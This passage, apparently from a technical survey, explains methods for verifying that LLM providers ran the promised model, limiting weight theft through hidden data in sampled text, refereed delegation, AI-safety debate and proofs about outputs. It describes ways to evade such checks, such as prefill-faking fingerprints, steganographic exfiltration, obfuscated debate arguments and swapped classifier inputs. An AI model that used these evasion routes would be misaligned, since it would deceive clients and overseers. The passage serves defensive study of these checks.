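A matching fingerprint shows that somebody ran the right model over the reply, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could generate the text with a small model, then run the promised model over it once to produce a matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing because the provider still has to do the promised model's computation, but by their own estimate, prefill is several times cheaper than decoding. In the example above, with 512 prompt tokens and 128 reply tokens, the provider would spend 640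 units plus whatever the small model needs, instead of 1,152.

In the *VeriLLM* design, the verifier defends against this attack by also checking that the recomputed scores lead to the token in the reply. This works at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures, a provider can claim that almost any plausible token was drawn at random, unless the verifier can repeat the draw.

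### Fixing the random draws

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, lets the verifier repeat the draws. The client sends a seed with the request, and both sides derive the same random numbers from it. Popular servers such as vLLM use these numbers in a procedure called Gumbel-Max sampling. The server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

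$$s_i = z_i + T\,g_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

The verifier computes the totals in its own run. If $\hat t$ is the token it would have picked and $t^*$ is the one in the reply, it records the gap

$$\delta = s_{\hat t} - s_{t^*}$$

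The gap is the expected token's total minus the total of the token in the reply, so it is zero if the tokens match. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 at temperature 1, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.3 and 1.2. The totals are 2.3 and 2.2, so the verifier expects the first token. If the reply has the second, the gap is only 0.1, and a small rounding difference on another GPU could explain it. If the random numbers are instead 1.5 and 0.2, the totals are 3.5 and 1.2, and a reply with the second token has a gap of 2.3, which is very unlikely to come from rounding.

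The verifier caps very large gaps, so that a single outlier can't decide the result, and averages the gaps over many tokens. It then compares this average with averages from honest runs. The provider sends only the reply.

#### How many tokens the test needs

The team tested three models in nine configurations each, with about a million generated tokens per configuration. The honest runs used two types of GPU and either one or four GPUs per model. More than 98% of honest tokens matched the verifier's choice exactly, but the match rate often stayed above 95% after minor changes to the configuration. A single token is therefore weak evidence, and the verifier has to combine many.

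The table shows roughly how many tokens the test needed to separate honest from changed configurations almost perfectly at a 1% false-alarm rate. It also covers Activation-DiFR, the team's version of a fingerprint.

| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 300 | 2–4 |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 | Does not check sampling |
| 8-bit KV cache | 1,000–5,000 | 4 on Llama 3.1 8B, up to 20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B |
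| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand | Does not check sampling |

In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the verifier multiply each token's internal vector by the same random matrix, which reduces it from thousands of numbers to between 2 and 32. Such matrices roughly preserve distances, so if two short vectors are far apart, the long ones were too. These fingerprints need 25–75% less data than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy. They detect small changes much sooner than Token-DiFR because the internal values shift even when the token stays the same. But, as with TOPLOC, the provider can also compute them for text from another model.

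The Token-DiFR figures in the table apply best to the two 8-billion-parameter models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest results varied so much across GPUs that the verifier could not reliably detect the change in temperature from the average gap unless it used the same GPUs and software as the provider.

For the same model, an honest run with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM produced gaps about as large as an 8-bit KV cache did. The team left these runs out of its main definition of honest behaviour. A verifier also has to decide which implementations to accept as honest, because each one it accepts makes a dishonest provider harder to detect.

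#### What the seed adds

Without a seed, a verifier can still measure how surprising the reply is under the promised model, as the *API-TAIL* audit does. But a provider can match an average in many ways. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average surprise matched the original's, and such a test then did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the change, because with a fixed seed nearly every token has only one correct value.

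Clients can use Token-DiFR today on open models at temperature zero, where no seed is necessary. A provider could exploit this by running the promised model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary requests, the client must be able to set the seed and know exactly how the server uses it to choose tokens.

The team also hasn't tested the check with speculative decoding, where a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. This is a common way to speed up servers, and each variant of it would need its own version of the check.

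### How much hidden information a reply can carry

A fixed seed also limits what a hacked server can hide in its replies. Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who controls an inference server and wants to steal the model's weights. Companies can slow such a theft by limiting how much data leaves their data centers, and Anthropic has adopted such limits, according to a summary of the work by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. But a large service sends out about a terabyte of tokens a day in replies that it can't block.

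Random sampling lets an attacker hide data in normal-looking text. If two next words are equally likely, the attacker can choose one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. A trusted machine that has the seed can re-run the model and check which word is correct. The attacker then has a choice only when the two words' final scores are so close that ordinary rounding differences could have reversed their order. Measuring how often this happens on honest servers gives an upper limit on how much information the attacker can hide.

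For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limit was below 0.5% of the traffic. If a service sends out 1,000 GB a day, an attacker could hide at most 5 GB in that traffic, so stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the model may be out of date, and the company will have had months to notice the break-in. The limit doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because its replies would match the re-run.

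The paper is less clear about how often the check wrongly flags an honest server's output. Its abstract gives a false-positive rate below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, but its list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$%, which is a hundred times lower. The check classifies individual tokens, so the rate probably applies to each token. If so, a 500-token reply would contain five false alarms on average at the higher rate, and about one reply in twenty would contain a false alarm at the lower rate.

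#### Combining evidence from many replies

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured the same problem on four models. The re-run differed from honest servers' output on only 0.40–1.75% of tokens, but 41–87% of replies contained at least one such token, so an alarm that goes off at the first mismatch would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

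Their method keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and changes after every reply. Suppose at most 10% of honest replies contain a mismatch with a gap above some limit. The verifier can then multiply the score by 5.5 after a reply with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after any other. For honest traffic, the average factor is at most

$$0.1 \cdot 5.5 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 1$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. If an attacker causes more mismatches, it does. A theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the score of an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, no matter how long the verifier watches. The 10% figure in the example comes from a calibration on honest replies, which may underestimate the true rate. The team allows another 0.5% for this, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. This holds as long as the prompts,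 the model and the server software stay similar to those in the calibration.

In simulations, the method caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can still escape detection by leaking data very slowly, so the method works better against theft of a whole model than theft of a short secret.

### Verifiers without a GPU

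A re-run requires enough GPU memory for the whole model. In the comparison by Baser and colleagues, TOPLOC's verifier used 71 GB for Llama-2-13B. The verifier in their own system, TensorCommitments, needs no GPU because it recomputes only selected values from the committed residual stream. For a 10.2-second inference run, the prover needed another 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) and the verifier took 12 milliseconds (0.12%). The prover's overhead was also below 1% for newer models with 9 to 14 billion parameters.

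TensorCommitments detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with TOPLOC's 82.59%. Its lead was largest against attacks that changed the prompt, and it caught 90% of 4-bit copies of the model. These rates were measured on particular sets of attacks, so they do not establish a cryptographic soundness error.

A prover who knows how the verifier chooses layers can escape detection more often. By default, the verifier favors the layers that affect the output most. If it always chose those, the prover could always escape detection by changing only other layers, although only 4% of the attacks in the test both escaped and changed the output. If the verifier chose entirely at random, 20% of attacks escaped, and 11% both escaped and changed the output. Baser and colleagues therefore recommend mixing the two rules.

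The commitments also depend on a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them. Anyone who kept a copy could open a commitment to false values.

#### Hiding test questions in encrypted prompts

A client without a GPU can also check outputs through private inference, in which the provider runs the model on an encrypted prompt that it can't read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses the encryption to hide test questions in the prompt.

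The client inserts three "sentinel" tokens at random positions in the prompt. It sets up attention so that the sentinels and the rest of the prompt don't affect each other. The client gets the correct scores for the sentinels from a public list that a trusted party computed in advance. If the provider returns different scores for them, it used a different model. The provider can't treat the sentinels specially, because it doesn't know which tokens they are. For a 100-token prompt, its chance of guessing all three positions is about 1 in 177,000.

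The scores identify a model very precisely. The absolute differences between two sets of scores added up to at most 11 for honest runs on different batch sizes, and to at least 471 for a model that had received one extra step of training.

But checking the sentinels doesn't show whether the provider processed the tokens around them correctly. With some kinds of encryption, a provider could process a random half of the tokens and return nonsense for the rest. The half it processed would still have a 1 in 8 chance of including all three sentinels.

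The team's second protocol makes this harder by adding one of 100 secret noise patterns to the prompt's tokens. A small program on the client's side then identifies the pattern from the final vectors. A provider that skipped a token has to guess the pattern, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right. The program is correct about 99% of the time, but the protocol requires a correct answer for every token. If errors were independent, an honest provider would fail on 63% of prompts with 100 tokens. A more lenient rule would fix this but would also make it easier for a dishonest provider to pass.

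The second protocol took 22.1 seconds to generate one token with Llama-2-7B from a 128-token prompt, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM. For 100 tokens, it took 38 minutes and zkLLM took ten hours. Newer succinct proofs such as Sable's are much faster than both. Encryption takes up most of the 22.1 seconds, so the protocol makes sense mainly for clients who want privacy anyway. It also needs public weights and two servers that don't collude.

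*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) has since proposed another protocol with both properties, for devices such as smartphones that can't run large open models themselves.

### Closed models

All of these methods need the weights, at least to prepare the check. Clients of a closed model don't have them and usually can't set the seed either. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit, and the conference version of *DiFR* presents Token-DiFR as a method for open-weight models. Clients of the most widely used commercial models therefore can't run the check that takes the least compute.

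The provider can re-run the model itself, and it has reasons to. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's servers that sometimes prevented the most likely token from being chosen. Claude occasionally answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters, and the company took weeks to find the cause. Regular comparison with a trusted re-run could have revealed the bug much sooner. But these checks protect clients only against mistakes and break-ins, because a provider who wants to deceive clients won't report itself.

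If the provider gives an outside auditor access to the weights, the seeds and the sampling code on a secure machine, the auditor can re-run a random sample of real replies and publish only the result. This requires clients to trust the auditor and the provider to trust it with the weights.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit in which the weights stay with the provider. The provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model. During normal service, it records the scores used to choose each token and expert, and sends the user a commitment to those scores with each reply. The record takes about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, and the provider can delete it after a set time if nobody asks for an audit.

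The auditor sends requests like any other user. Once it has the replies and the commitments, it identifies itself and demands a proof that the replies came from the published model. By then the provider can no longer change its answers. The auditor's requests must still look like ordinary traffic, or the provider could treat them differently.

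## Settling disputes between provers

A client who has no GPU and gets no proof from the provider can send the same request to two providers. If their replies differ, at least one has made a false claim, and the client can find out which by checking a single step of the computation.

### Refereed delegation

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this method, called refereed delegation, for ordinary computer programs. As Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues explain in *Verde* (2025), if two provers start from the same input and end with different outputs, there must be a step that both begin in the same state (the full contents of the program's memory) but finish in different states. The verifier, here called the referee, finds that step by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, and carries out only that step.

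Suppose a program has 1,024 steps. The provers agree on state 0, which is the input, and disagree on state 1,024, which contains the output. In each round, the referee asks both for a hash of the state in the middle of the disputed stretch, then continues with the second half if the hashes match and the first half if they differ. The table shows the search when one prover makes an error in step 700.

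| Round | State compared | Hashes | Disputed stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Match | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Differ | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Match | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | Differ | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Match | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Match | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Match | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | Differ | 696 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Match | 698 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Match | 699 to 700 |

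The referee then gets state 699, checks it against the hash that both provers sent, carries out step 700 and sees whose result is right.

Lying about the states in between doesn't help the dishonest prover. Whatever hashes it sends, the disputed stretch always starts with a state both provers accept and ends with one they dispute. The honest prover only accepts correct states, so the dishonest one eventually has to defend a single step that leads from a correct state to a wrong one. Doubling the program's length adds one round, so a billion steps take 30 rounds.

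A random spot check would almost certainly miss one wrong step among 1,024, but this search always finds one. However, it needs a second prover to run the whole computation, which at least doubles the total work, and at least one prover must be honest. With several provers, the referee can settle their disagreements in pairs, and a single honest prover wins against any number of dishonest ones, whereas a majority vote would need more than half to be honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee accepts a false output, and if they all give the same false reply, there is no dispute to settle.

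### Verde and reproducible arithmetic

Verde, from the company Gensyn, applies this method to neural networks, mainly for training but also for inference. In training, the state includes all the weights and can take up many gigabytes. The provers first find the training step where they diverged. Each sends the hashes of up to 100 saved states at once, which takes fewer rounds than halving the stretch each time. They then re-run only the disputed stretch and save states more often. With 20 saved states per level, each prover re-runs about 5% of the training.

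Each prover sends one hash for each operator in the disputed step, covering the operator's type, connections, inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operator whose hashes differ and opens both provers' records of it.

- If the records disagree about the type or the connections, the referee looks at the agreed description of the model.
- If they disagree about an input that came from an earlier operator, that operator's record settles the matter, because both provers accepted it. If the input is a weight, the honest prover can show with a Merkle proof that it belongs to the agreed starting state.
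- If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes the operator from the agreed inputs.

Only the last case requires arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Two different claims about a matrix product must differ in at least one entry, so the referee could reduce this further by recomputing only that entry, which takes a single weighted sum.

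If honest provers' results differed by a rounding error, the search might stop at that harmless difference, and the referee's own result might match neither claim. Verde therefore comes with RepOps, a library that adds numbers in the same order on different types of GPU. Inference with a Llama model of about one billion parameters took 58% longer with RepOps than with ordinary software on an A100 GPU, and 218% longer on the older T4. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it took 98% longer on an A100. These tests used FP32, and RepOps cannot yet run a model spread over several GPUs. The published benchmarks don't measure how long a full dispute takes.

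Verde also has no system of payments or deposits. Arun and colleagues note that someone would have to pay providers for duplicate runs and for taking part in disputes, and that the providers would have to be independent. Two companies that rent the same data center could fail in the same way.

Anchuri and colleagues' path test can easily miss a change to a single neuron, so they use a second server to catch what it misses. Their protocol uses the same halving scheme and requires at least one server to be honest. If the servers disagree, it identifies the correct output in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the model's size, so a model a thousand times larger needs only about ten more rounds. Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, settle disputes in a similar way.

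### TAO's dispute game

TAO lets honest results differ slightly, so providers can keep their usual GPU programs. The provider posts a hash that covers the model, the request and the reply. If nobody opens a dispute before a deadline, the reply becomes final. Anyone can open a dispute if they re-run the model and their result differs from the provider's by more than the calibrated thresholds allow.

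The provider then divides the model's operators into $N$ consecutive slices and posts hashes of the values that enter and leave each one. The challenger re-runs the slices and picks the first whose output deviates too much. They repeat this on the chosen slice until one operator is left. On BERT-large, Yao and colleagues measured about 11 rounds with two slices and about 3 with 12 or more slices. On Qwen3-8B, a dispute took 13 rounds with two slices.

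The challenger now recomputes the last operator. If any value in the provider's result lies outside the theoretical rounding bound, the challenger demands a proof that it lies inside, which the provider can't give. If the result is within that loose bound but outside the measured thresholds, each member of a small committee re-runs the operator and votes. This requires most of the committee to be honest, which is a stronger assumption than one honest prover.

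With two slices per round, the challenger in a dispute did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass (a single run through the model). This is roughly as expected, since re-running a half, then a quarter, then an eighth adds up to about one pass. The challenger also needs a full run beforehand to notice the problem. Yao and colleagues used an Ethereum test network to record commitments and enforce deadlines. Each reply used about 226,000 gas, Ethereum's unit for computing work, and each dispute used about 2 million. A simple payment uses 21,000, so even an undisputed reply uses as much gas as about 11 payments. A trusted company could keep the records instead.

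Tolerating small shifts weakens the guarantee of refereed delegation. If a dishonest provider used permitted shifts to reach a false output, the search would end at an operator that passes its check, and the honest challenger would lose. In tests, no attack on the measured thresholds produced a false output this way.

#### Deposits and deadlines

Both the provider and the challenger pay a deposit, and the loser of a dispute forfeits a penalty, part of which goes to a winning challenger. A party that misses a deadline loses the round, so both have to stay online. To make running a cheaper model unprofitable, the penalty $S$ must satisfy

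$$S > \frac{C - C'}{d - \epsilon_2}$$

where $C$ is the cost of honest inference, $C'$ the cost of the cheaper model, $d$ the probability that a false reply leads to a penalty, and $\epsilon_2$ the probability that an honest one does. Suppose honest inference costs one cent, the cheaper model costs 0.2 cents, and someone checks 5% of replies without ever accusing an honest provider. The penalty then has to be more than about 16 cents.

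It is less clear who would do the checking. A challenger needs about as much computing power as the provider and earns nothing when the reply is correct. If one reply in a thousand is false, the reward for catching it has to cover the cost of about a thousand re-runs. TAO therefore adds random audits, which users pay for through a fee. The calculation also assumes that steering the model towards a particular false answer costs more than the provider earns from the request. It leaves out other gains, such as a bribe for recommending a product.

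### Debate with a human judge

The referee in these systems can settle the last step because that step is a defined calculation. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar contest for questions that need human judgement. Two AI models argue about whether an answer is correct, regardless of which model produced it, and a person decides which side is right. They wanted to use this contest to train models on tasks that are too long or difficult for people to check directly.

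*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats the task as a list of instructions, some of which ask for a human judgement. One model, Alice, carries out the instructions and writes down every step. A second model, Bob, can dispute a step, and the judge checks only that one. For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice collects the studies, excludes those with clear flaws and combines the rest. If Bob objects to the exclusion of one study, the judge only has to decide whether that study is flawed.

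If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the honest side would win every debate, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a task with $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to $T \log T$, while the number of human judgements stays constant. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that if every step is a simple logical operation, $\log_2 s + 3$ bits are enough for the judge to read in a computation with $s$ operations. With a billion operations, one debater needs 30 bits to name an operation, and the judge reads three more for its output and two inputs.

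#### When people disagree

The main theorem of the 2023 paper allows for people who give different answers. At each step, Alice states a probability, such as a 75% chance that a reviewer would call the study flawed, and a random draw decides which answer she continues with. If Bob objects, many people answer the question, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

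This works only if small changes in human opinion cannot change the result much. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities that the whole task ends in "yes" under two slightly different sets of human answers, the theorem requires

$$|p - p'| < K\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference in the probability of any single answer. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 60%, which repeated debates can increase. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to $K^2 T \log T$, and the number of human judgements in proportion to $K^2$.

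If a contract is valid only when all of its 1,000 clauses are, $K$ is large. When each clause's chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all of them pass falls to 37%, so $K$ must be above 630. The debate then saves no human work, because $K^2$ is about 400,000, far more than the number of clauses.

The theorem shows that the number of human judgements needed stays constant as the task gets longer, but that number can still be too large to be practical. With the published constants, even $K = 1$ requires about 20 million human answers on the disputed step. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers accurately, and that people could in principle check the whole argument step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified a slightly different version of the protocol in Lean but did not train any models with it.

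### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step can make an argument extremely long. In a recursive debate, Alice instead splits her claim into a few smaller ones, Bob picks one to challenge, and Alice splits that one again, so they develop only one branch of the argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes pointed out that a dishonest Alice can exploit this by choosing smaller claims that Bob can't check.

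Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly show with a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. So Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but can only guess which. If he picks a true claim, he loses. If he picks the false one, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that arguments like Alice's also came up in early experiments, without anyone designing them.

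Refereed delegation avoids this problem because both provers run the same agreed program, so the honest one can always recompute any step. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by making Alice write everything out.

#### Bob gives probabilities instead

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice chooses which claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. In the last round, a human decides whether the claim is true, and Alice wins or loses the difference between Bob's estimate and the truth.

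In the prime-number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice can't find the false one either, she might pick a claim at random and say that 90% is too low. She wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. In the full protocol, Alice also earns rewards in earlier rounds when Bob's estimates contradict each other.

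But Bob could give the same answer to a correct proof with ten necessary steps. By saying that exactly one step is wrong, he rejects the whole proof, although his estimate for each step is off by only 10 percentage points. Alice then wins very little for being right. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. If Bob's probability for each smaller claim is off by at most $\varepsilon$, his probability for the main claim must be off by at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

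The ten-step proof has $\rho = 10$, because 10% doubt about each step can completely overturn the conclusion. A claim supported by three pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough, has $\rho = 1.5$, because Bob has to doubt each piece with a probability of two-thirds to reject the claim outright.

In a debate with $d$ levels, an honest Alice who can answer all the smaller claims and whose argument is stable earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. Any Alice, honest or not, earns at most

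$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

against a suitable Bob, where $\eta$ is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. The upper limit holds even for unstable arguments. A false claim therefore can't win by being fragile, but a true claim may lose if Alice knows only fragile arguments for it.

Stability also determines how many debates training needs to get a useful signal. With ten levels and three pieces of evidence for every claim, the number is on the order of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, if each claim needs two of them. If each claim needs all three, the number is about $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

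Bob needs at most a multiple of Alice's compute, but the multiple can be huge. With $q$ smaller claims per level, the bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it in practice. It is an open question whether ordinary training would find such a strategy.

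The current theorem dates from July 2026. An earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected.

#### What experiments have covered

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran no experiments with prover-estimator debate. They recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always faces a strong opponent. Earlier experiments with other forms of debate used language models as both debaters and judges, and found some signs that debate made the judgements more accurate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also cites large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. None of this work tests the theorems' conditions, especially stability.

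The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, gives reasons to doubt that ordinary arguments meet these conditions. Most arguments contain at least one unstable step. For example, if Alice misreads the question at the start, later evidence will not help. Several pieces of evidence may also come from the same source, and human judges share biases that a dishonest debater could exploit.

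Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question the need for a second model, since debate assumes that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. They prove that a single prover is enough if changing a small fraction of the human answers doesn't change the result, because the verifier can then check a random sample. If changing 1% of the answers never affects the result, the verifier needs on the order of 100 human answers, however many the full task involves. But when a result can depend on any one of thousands of answers, a single-prover method would have to check them all.

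## Proving that an output lies in a permitted set

A proof of inference establishes that $y = F(W, x)$, meaning that the agreed model $F$ with the committed weights $W$ turned the prompt $x$ into the reply $y$. It leaves open whether

$$y \in S(x)$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of acceptable replies to that prompt.

Different claims about a model's outputs need different kinds of proof. A short program can check whether a list is sorted, but deciding whether a text would help someone build a weapon takes human judgement or a trained classifier. Checking a single reply cannot show that a model stays within the permitted set for a whole range of inputs.

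### Outputs that anyone can check

Suppose Alice asks a model to sort a list of a thousand names. A program can check the reply by comparing each name with the one before it and confirming that the list contains the same thousand names as the original. The program doesn't need a trace, the model's weights or a commitment. If the reply passes, Alice knows that the list is right, but not whether it came from the model she paid for.

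Other outputs are hard to check on their own, but the producer can help by attaching a proof. The computer scientist George Necula proposed this for software in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) explains that the producer ships a program with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the host computer checks the proof before running the program. The policy might be, for example, that the program never reads memory outside its own area. Finding the proof can take a lot of work, but checking it is mechanical, and the host doesn't have to trust the producer. If an attacker alters the program on its way to the host, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy. A program that passes the check may still be useless or do harm that the policy doesn't cover.

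A language model can write a program and its proof, but most of its output is ordinary text, for which nobody has a formal policy. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) therefore leaves the model unverified and uses the proof checker Lean to prove properties of the structured steps around it.

One of these certificates is for answers based on retrieved documents. The system splits an answer into individual claims and sorts them by whether the documents support a claim, contradict it, do both or do neither. It blocks the answer if the total weight of the claims with evidence against them exceeds a limit. Koomullil gives the example of a drug recommendation that has an evidence score of 95% but claims that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's permitted range, when the drug's label shows that it is not. A score that counts only support would let the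 recommendation through. If the answer had 20 equally important claims, the contradicted one would have a weight of 5%, and a limit of 2% would block the answer.

Lean checks the sum and the comparison with the limit. But a language model decides how to split the answer and whether a document contradicts a claim, and the proof assumes these decisions are correct. Koomullil's certificates name each such assumption, so an auditor who doubts one can reject the certificate.

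Koomullil tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. The check caught every contradiction Koomullil inserted, with a false-block rate of 6.4%. A simpler check based on text similarity had a false-block rate of 26.6% when set to catch every contradiction. These results come from the fifth version of the test protocol, after changes to the hypotheses, so they need replication on other data.

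Another certificate covers the actions of AI agents. Each type of action has conditions that must hold before and after it, and a small program blocks the action if Lean can't confirm them. In a simulated file system, this stopped 67% of injected unsafe actions, short of Koomullil's 95% target, and blocked no legitimate ones. A list of forbidden patterns stopped 28% of the unsafe actions. The attacks that got through exploited gaps in the written conditions rather than errors in the proofs.

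### Models that learn to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a "self-proving" model that gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier, which may send the model queries over several rounds, is an ordinary program that people have written and analysed. For every input and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most $s$, its soundness error, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

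The model's own success rate is an average. For inputs drawn at random from a given distribution, a model is $\beta$-self-proving if

$$\Pr[\text{verifier accepts}] \ge \beta$$

The model's answers are then correct with probability at least $\beta - s$. When the model fails on a particular input, the verifier rejects the answer, so the user knows about the failure. A user who knows only that a model is 99% accurate can't tell which answers are wrong.

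The team tested this on finding the largest number that divides two others. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 4 and −5, for which

$$4 \cdot 252 - 5 \cdot 198 = 18$$

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, so it can't be larger than 18. If the model claimed 9, no valid pair would exist, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The soundness error is therefore zero.

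Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

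After training on answers and proofs, the model was nearly always right but often failed to prove its answers. A user who insisted on a proof would have rejected almost four in ten correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generated its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted. This took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the other methods, and it works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Training the model on the steps of the calculation that leads to the proof worked much better.

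So far, each task needs its own model. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, but producing the proofs may take too much computing to be practical. The verifier also needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which doesn't exist for a request such as "help me word this apology". The UK AI Security Institute's list of open questions includes how well the problems with provable guarantees correspond to real uses.

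Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a popular way of training large language models, as a version of their method. During this training, a checker grades the model's attempts at practice problems. The trained model is more accurate on average, but users normally get no proof with its answers, so they have no guarantee that a particular answer is correct.

### Including a classifier in the proof

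Where no exact test exists, a provider can have a second model score the reply and include that model in the proof. The claim is then

$$y = F(W, x) \quad\text{and}\quad G(V, y) \ge t$$

where $G$ is a classifier with weights $V$ that gives safer replies higher scores, and $t$ is the lowest acceptable score. The provider commits to both sets of weights. The proof must also show that the classifier read the same reply that the model wrote, which is the wiring requirement again.

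A client who has the reply and a copy of the classifier can run the classifier directly. A proof is useful if the classifier is too large for the client to run, or if the provider keeps it secret to make it harder to evade. A proof also helps if the replies are secret. For example, a provider could show a regulator that every reply passed a safety filter without handing over its customers' conversations.

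The classifier reads the finished reply in a single pass, so proving its score is like proving a prefill run. If the work of proving grows in proportion to the number of parameters, adding an 8-billion-parameter classifier to the proof for a 32-billion-parameter model increases the work by about a quarter. A verifier who only cares about the score needs only the classifier's proof, which takes about a fifth of the work of proving both models.

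In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured how long such a proof takes for reward models, which score the quality of replies and are used mainly to train other models. On one A100 GPU, generating a complete proof took 50 seconds for a model with 1 billion parameters and a 256-token text, and 206 seconds for one with 8 billion parameters and a 512-token text. Three quarters of the 206 seconds went into tying the computation to the committed weights. Auditors checked proofs in 2 to 5 seconds. Each check shows them a few values derived from the weights, so the weights aren't completely hidden.

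The proof must also specify which request it belongs to. Liao and colleagues tested an ordinary proof of inference on two very small models. The proof remained valid when they changed the request, the number format, the model commitment, the verifier or the order of the steps. An old proof also remained valid when they replayed it. A provider could have used any of these substitutions to pass off one score as another. When the claim included all these details, the verifier rejected every substitution.

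The system's proof starts from the vectors that enter the first layer, so it doesn't cover the conversion from text to tokens to vectors. A dishonest provider could therefore feed in the vectors of a harmless reply and attach the resulting score to a harmful one. Solberg's Sable avoids a similar problem by proving which rows of the embedding table the model used. If the classifier splits text into tokens differently from the model that wrote the reply, the proof also needs to cover the conversion to the classifier's tokens.

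Rounding also affects the score, because the proof covers an integer version of the reward model. In 12 settings with 200 comparisons each, the integer and original versions gave the same reply the higher score 93.5% to 99% of the time. The difference between their scores grew with text length, averaging 2.3 points for the largest model at 1,024 tokens. A provider would have to choose $t$ for the integer version, since a reply that narrowly passes in one version could fail in the other.

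#### A good score is not the same as a safe reply

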